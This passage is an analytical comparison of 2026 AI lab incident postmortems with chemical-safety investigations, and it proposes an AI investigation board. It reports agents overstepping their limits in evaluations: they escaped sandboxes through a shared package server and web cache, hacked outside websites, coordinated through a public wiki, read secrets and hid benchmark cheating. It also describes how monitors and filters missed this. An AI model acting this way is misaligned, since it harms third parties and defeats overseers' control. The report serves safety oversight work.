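The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled on the NTSB, in 2017. The United States later created a similar body for cybersecurity, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which began work in 2022. Its members were government officials and industry experts who studied major attacks. The board had no subpoena power, but Microsoft cooperated with its investigation, and in a 2024 report the board called the company's security culture inadequate. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating another major attack.

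That history suggests a public body can criticise a powerful company even without legal powers, perhaps because refusing to cooperate with a government inquiry looks bad. It also shows how easily an administration can end an investigation. The CSB has lasted longer, probably because closing it requires Congress to agree.

Like the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), an AI investigation board would need to have a right of access but no power to issue fines. It would also need authority to investigate near misses and a rule requiring them to be reported, since most of the serious test incidents so far caused limited harm. Funding for several years at a time would make the board harder to shut down during an inquiry, and letting members stay until their successors arrive would keep vacancies from leaving it unable to approve reports.

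The board could be small, since the CSB has about 42 staff and only a few companies run the most advanced models. Computing could be a bigger expense. METR's credits for one inquiry were worth about $400,000, so ten inquiries on that scale would use more than a quarter of a budget the size of the CSB's. Congress could require the company under investigation to provide the computing power, as long as the company had no say in how investigators used it.

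A government investigation board would find it hard to hire staff, because few people can interpret millions of words of agent transcripts and AI companies pay far more than governments. The board could borrow specialists from organisations such as METR for each case, but it would have to exclude anyone who had recently worked for the company under investigation or hoped to work there.

Giving the job to an existing AI testing agency would be quicker, and AISI already has the staff and technical skill. But AISI has had a test incident of its own, and it depends on AI companies for early access to their models. The NTSB had a similar conflict of interest when it was part of the Department of Transportation, and Congress made it fully independent in 1975 so that it could investigate the department's failures. AISI's plan to have METR review its case is a reasonable substitute for now, though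 AISI, like OpenAI, will be choosing its own investigator.

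## How do AI lab postmortems compare with chemical-industry reports?

AI labs write up incidents much as software companies write up outages. Engineers can usually reverse an outage within hours, and most of the people who need the explanation work at the same company. Chemical-industry reports often follow deaths or injuries, and their readers include regulators, unions and rival companies that run the same equipment. Once agents had broken into other companies, the labs also had to satisfy similar readers outside the company.

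### The software tradition

In 2012 John Allspaw, who ran technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, described the company's "blameless" postmortems. Engineers whose actions had contributed to an outage explained what they had done, seen, expected and assumed. In return, Etsy promised not to punish them. Allspaw drew on the work of Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who had studied aviation accidents, so the software and industrial traditions have some sources in common.

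Google helped spread the practice of writing postmortems with its 2016 book *Site Reliability Engineering*. The book advises companies to decide in advance which events require a postmortem, such as any loss of data, and to have senior engineers review the draft. Its sample postmortem lists each fix with the person responsible and a tracking number.

By 2025, labs were using postmortems to explain how their models behaved. That April, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering and published a detailed account within days. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because its other tests and early users' reactions looked good, a decision it later called wrong. In September 2025, Anthropic described three overlapping infrastructure bugs that had made Claude's answers worse for weeks. It explained why its tests had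 missed the bugs and how its privacy rules had made the bad answers harder for engineers to examine.

OpenAI's 2025 account showed why sensible people had launched a faulty model. Its 2026 report gives no comparable explanation of the decisions to let a run continue in June and to restart the tests in July. A blameless postmortem should make such explanations easier, but legal caution could be why the report omits them. OpenAI faced greater legal risk in 2026, and it acknowledges that outside lawyers, assisted by experts including the security company CrowdStrike, took part in its response.

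### The 2026 reports side by side

The table compares the labs' reports with the CSB's inquiry into Texas City. The time to first disclosure starts on the day each organisation discovered its own involvement.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI | CSB on Texas City |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first disclosure | 1 day, with a full report 36 days later | 6 days, with a fuller assessment in September | 7 days | Preliminary findings within the year, final report after two years |
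| Timeline | Timed to the minute, April to July | Detailed for the agents' actions, with few dates | Dates of the activity, detection and containment | From the 1950s to the explosion |
| Evidence limits stated | Rarely | Briefly in July, thoroughly in September | Yes | Yes |
| Several causes traced | Yes | Yes, by September | Yes | Yes |
| Organisational decisions explained | Mentioned but not explained | Some | Partly | Yes |
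| Outside review | METR on the agents' behaviour, CrowdStrike on key findings | Agreement with METR | METR review planned | The CSB was itself an outsider |
| Corrective actions with owner and date | Neither | Neither | Neither | Named recipients |
| Later verification | Tests of monitoring on past transcripts | Tests of monitoring on the incidents | Follow-up post on 1 October | Board votes on each response |

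OpenAI gives the best timeline but explains the limits of its evidence poorly. It often writes that it found "no evidence" of further harm without saying how complete its records were, and it omits that some transcripts broke off early, which METR reported. AISI was more careful, saying that it had seen only a few events under specific conditions and couldn't yet tell when the agent understood it was acting on the real world.

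Anthropic gets "some" for organisational decisions because it explained why it released the version of Claude Mythos 5 trained without deliberately impossible tasks, a choice that made it look bad. It says it was unsure of the tasks' quality at the time and had weak evidence that they made the model lazy. It doesn't explain why nobody checked whether Irregular's machines were offline. AISI explained that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models, but not who should have reconsidered that judgement or when.

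None of the three AI lab postmortems listed an owner or a deadline for its fixes. On this point, they fell short of both Google's sample postmortem and the chemical industry's practice.

The table omits Epoch AI because somebody else ran the test that targeted its website. Epoch AI can report what the agents probed and whether they got any data, but only the testers can explain why the agents could reach the site or what has changed since.

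### How the accounts changed

OpenAI (2026) published its first statement on 21 July and added updates on 28 and 29 July. Much of that account looked different by the end of August, and much of Anthropic's looked different by September.

| | First account | Later account |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI:** the second model | "An even more capable pre-release model" | A research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, never meant for release |
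| **OpenAI:** when the trouble began | During the July test | Agents had misused the package server since April |
| **OpenAI:** how agents got online | They moved through the research network to a machine with internet access | They made the package server send requests for them |
| **Anthropic:** number of incidents | Three | Four |
| **Anthropic:** main cause | The test set-up | The test set-up, biased reasoning and recklessness |
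| **Anthropic:** the research model | It stopped when it recognised a real target | It usually continued in reruns |

The change in OpenAI's account of how its agents got online has the most practical consequences. A lab that read the July version would check the connections between its internal machines, while one that read the August version would check the services that all its sandboxes share. OpenAI hasn't explained the difference. It may at first have confused the route to Hugging Face with the separate attack on its own network, in which agents did move from machine to machine.

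OpenAI also said in July that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the 19 July alert, but readers could not have known that staff had seen warning signs in May and June. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* points out that the August reports moved the incident's origin back to seven weeks before the breach and changed the account of the agents' goals.

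In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that connects a model to its tools). On 31 August, it added two alignment problems to its explanation but said its analysis was unfinished. The September assessment confirmed both problems.

BP's reports on Texas City likewise moved from the staff's mistakes to the causes behind them. Both companies began with causes that were close to the event and easy to establish, which is natural when working quickly. A misconfigured connection or a skipped procedure appears in the records, while a model's bias or a manager's priorities take much longer to demonstrate.

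AISI's account has needed less correction, partly because it left the hardest question open. AISI's 35-page technical report lists five "possible" factors, according to Out-Law. Labs can follow this example in an interim report. They can state firmly what happened and what others should check, but present causes as hypotheses and name the test that could disprove each one. In July, for example, Anthropic could have announced reruns to test whether its models' stated belief that they were in a simulation affected their actions.

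Labs also need to mark old accounts as superseded. Anthropic promised to update its July post if any details changed, but the only correction it notes there is to the name of OpenAI's evaluation. Someone who finds that post first will read an explanation that Anthropic no longer accepts. OpenAI did better by putting dated updates at the top of its original statement.

Even a full report can leave questions open. On 26 August, OpenAI wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in that day's summary it wrote that they "should have". OpenAI admitted a failure only in the summary, and a company that accepts it should have responded earlier has to find out why it didn't.

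Outsiders later found activity that OpenAI's report did not cover. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, traced agents' use of a public web security service back to at least 6 March. Agents had also tried three times to hack public data providers, including an Australian government website. The researchers could link only some of the activity to OpenAI. OpenAI's own timeline starts in April and focuses on its package server, so it would miss agents that did not go through that server.

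### What speed bought and what it cost

The labs deserve credit for publishing quickly. OpenAI's full report came out 37 days after it linked its agents to the attack, while the quickest inquiry the CSB finished in fiscal 2025 took about ten times as long. The comparison somewhat favors the labs, because they can search transcripts by computer and don't have to recover instruments from a burnt refinery. They also didn't have to negotiate access, because they were investigating themselves.

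OpenAI's first statement helped others almost immediately by prompting the review in which Anthropic found the open connection at Irregular. Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations before a model's release. If OpenAI had waited a year to publish, agents from several companies might have kept running on the same faulty set-up.

The first statement was less useful for deciding what to fix. Three days after the statement appeared, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more detail and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was continuing. According to Fortune, Hugging Face then published a 23-page report with OpenAI's help, and OpenAI added seven points to its own statement.

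Anthropic admits that rushing to disclose limited its early analysis and contributed to its missing the fourth incident. The resulting errors did limited harm, because its advice to isolate sandboxes and monitor runs was right whatever the models believed. But a lab that relied on the July explanation could have fixed its sandboxes without changing how it trained its models.

The pace of disclosure also depended on who else knew. OpenAI acknowledged the break-in five days after Hugging Face announced it. Anthropic came forward when the organisations it could reach hadn't noticed anything, which is better evidence of candour. Nolan reports that OpenAI stayed quiet for weeks about its agents' use of a German wiki as a message board.

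### Ranking the fixes

Safety specialists rank corrective actions by a hierarchy of controls. The best option is to remove the hazard or replace it with something less dangerous. Trevor Kletz summed up the case for removal in chemical plants as "What you don't have, can't leak." The next best option is an engineered safeguard, which works without anyone having to remember it. Procedures, warnings and training rank lower because people forget them or work around them, and protective equipment such as gloves comes last.

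The table applies this ranking to the labs' main measures. An instruction to an agent counts as a procedure.

| Measure | Cause it addresses | Rank | Last reported state |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | | |
| Remove the package server from research sandboxes | Agents used it to reach the internet and one another | Removal | Done |
| Isolate networks at two independent layers | The existing controls did not cover the server | Engineering | Under way |
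| Monitor chains of thought in tests | Monitors did not cover these tests | Engineering, if it stops runs automatically | Required for stronger models |
| Pause a run if staff can't rule out a real alarm within 30 minutes | On-call staff let a run continue | Procedure | In force |
| Decide who can approve a restart | Leaders resumed tests without understanding the message board | Procedure | Planned |
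| Reward models for stopping safely | Agents rarely gave up | Partial removal | Under way |
| **Anthropic** | | | |
| Block escape attempts and end the run | Nobody was watching live | Engineering | Running on internal cyber tests |
| Keep outside tests offline by default, and check before each evaluation | A connection was open and nobody had checked | Engineering, backed by procedure | In force |
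| Tell agents what is out of bounds | Prompts set no limits on targets | Procedure | In force |
| Confirm that each task can be solved | Agents without a workable task looked elsewhere | Removal | In force |
| **AISI** | | | |
| Add fine-grained network controls, and require a reason for internet access | Open access was the default | Engineering, backed by procedure | Controls being built in August |
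| Watch evaluations as they run | General security monitoring noticed too late | Engineering, if it blocks actions | Being introduced in August |
| Limit in advance what agents can do, and check that tasks are solvable | Designers trusted the models, and some tasks were misconfigured | Engineering and removal | Being added in August |

OpenAI's highest-ranked measure, removing the package server, was also among its quickest. It required no new technology, although it made research less convenient. OpenAI could also eliminate software installation during runs by building the packages into each sandbox beforehand.

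High-risk runs may still use a service that supplies stored copies of web content when they need it. On 26 May, agents used OpenAI's web cache to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay to other websites. If the new arrangement uses that cache, OpenAI needs to show that agents can no longer send anything out through it.

OpenAI's plan doesn't include checking that evaluation tasks are solvable, a simple measure that Anthropic and AISI have. OpenAI called unsolved tasks a significant reason why agents probed their sandboxes, but its plan relies on training models to stop when they can't finish. OpenAI has reason to keep some unsolved tasks, since a new model may be the first to solve one. But it could require a working human solution for each task to separate hard tasks from impossible ones.

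Anthropic's measures more closely match the causes it identified, and its filter can act before a person reads the alert. Its rule for prompts ranks low in the hierarchy, even though a clear prohibition stopped Claude Opus 4.7 in every rerun. The hierarchy ranks safeguards by how well they tend to hold up over time, and the next model may not follow prohibitions as reliably.

Irregular plans to recheck its fictional company names before each run, because someone may have registered a matching website since the last check. A stronger fix would be for Irregular to register the matching web addresses itself, so that no one else could own them. Irregular also plans to document each test's set-up with its customers, which directly addresses the misunderstanding over internet access.

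Irregular also mentions that it usually has 48 to 72 hours to deliver an evaluation, but it doesn't propose changing this. A chemical investigator would want to know whether that deadline had left enough time to check the connections and read the logs. If it hadn't, staff could end up skipping any added checks too, unless they were given more time.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rules

OpenAI's monitoring system aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, it pages staff at any hour, and they are expected to pause the activity if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the system meets its target, the pause comes within an hour of detection.

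OpenAI's security tool raised an alert at 12:03 on 19 July. The new rule would have required a pause by 12:33. Agents began reading stored secrets at 14:43, and responders started stopping the runs at 17:37. Pausing by 12:33 could therefore have protected the secrets.

That assumes the responders knew what to pause, but the July alert did not mention ExploitGym. OpenAI is developing a tool that can find and stop runs by model, task or type of work, but had not finished it when it announced the rule. Until the tool works, staff may have to choose between searching for the right run and halting far more research than necessary.

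The rule's main benefit is that staff now need a reason to let a run continue, whereas in June the run continued unless somebody decided to stop it. But the rule doesn't define a false alarm in a hacking test. The on-call staff on 27 June could have called their alert false because scanning is normal in such a test. OpenAI is drawing up a list of behaviours that must trigger escalation, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised contact between agents. Such a list would have covered the message board.

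OpenAI also wants runs to end automatically if nobody answers a page. This would replace part of the procedure with an engineered safeguard, which would matter most at night and at weekends.

### Evidence that the fixes work

OpenAI uses the heading "Changes made" for six parts of its plan, but it describes much of the work under those headings as still in progress. Under incident response, for example, it lists what a new protocol "will" do. Its September framework for tracking and reporting misaligned behaviour is a sign of progress on that part. The framework can't show whether the new sandboxes work, and METR's review did not cover the planned fixes.

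Anthropic states more clearly what it has finished. On 31 August, it reported that it had moved its high-risk cyber tests to stronger sandboxes and resumed most of the training it had paused. Some high-risk training environments still needed a manual review or a new version of the filter. Anthropic also searched recent internal tests and found no agent that had broken out of its sandbox tooling, but it found misconfigurations that models had used. None of these had led to a break-in elsewhere, and Anthropic was still correcting them.

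Anthropic also tested several safeguards on the transcripts of its three main incidents. It says its new live monitors catch the behaviour reliably. A separate filter that reviews actions in its coding product would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic thinks the research model's attack may have looked too much like a normal hacking exercise. Publishing the 7% figure gave other labs a reason not to rely on such a filter alone.

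AISI had resumed most of its evaluation work by 1 October, which shows it considered its fixes adequate. An outsider would need other evidence to judge them, such as how many escape attempts the new controls blocked in deliberate trials and how many got through.

A fix can work as designed but cover too few tests. Anthropic's rules for outside testers apply to cyber-related evaluations, so rules with the same scope would not have covered the alignment evaluation that led agents to Epoch AI's website.
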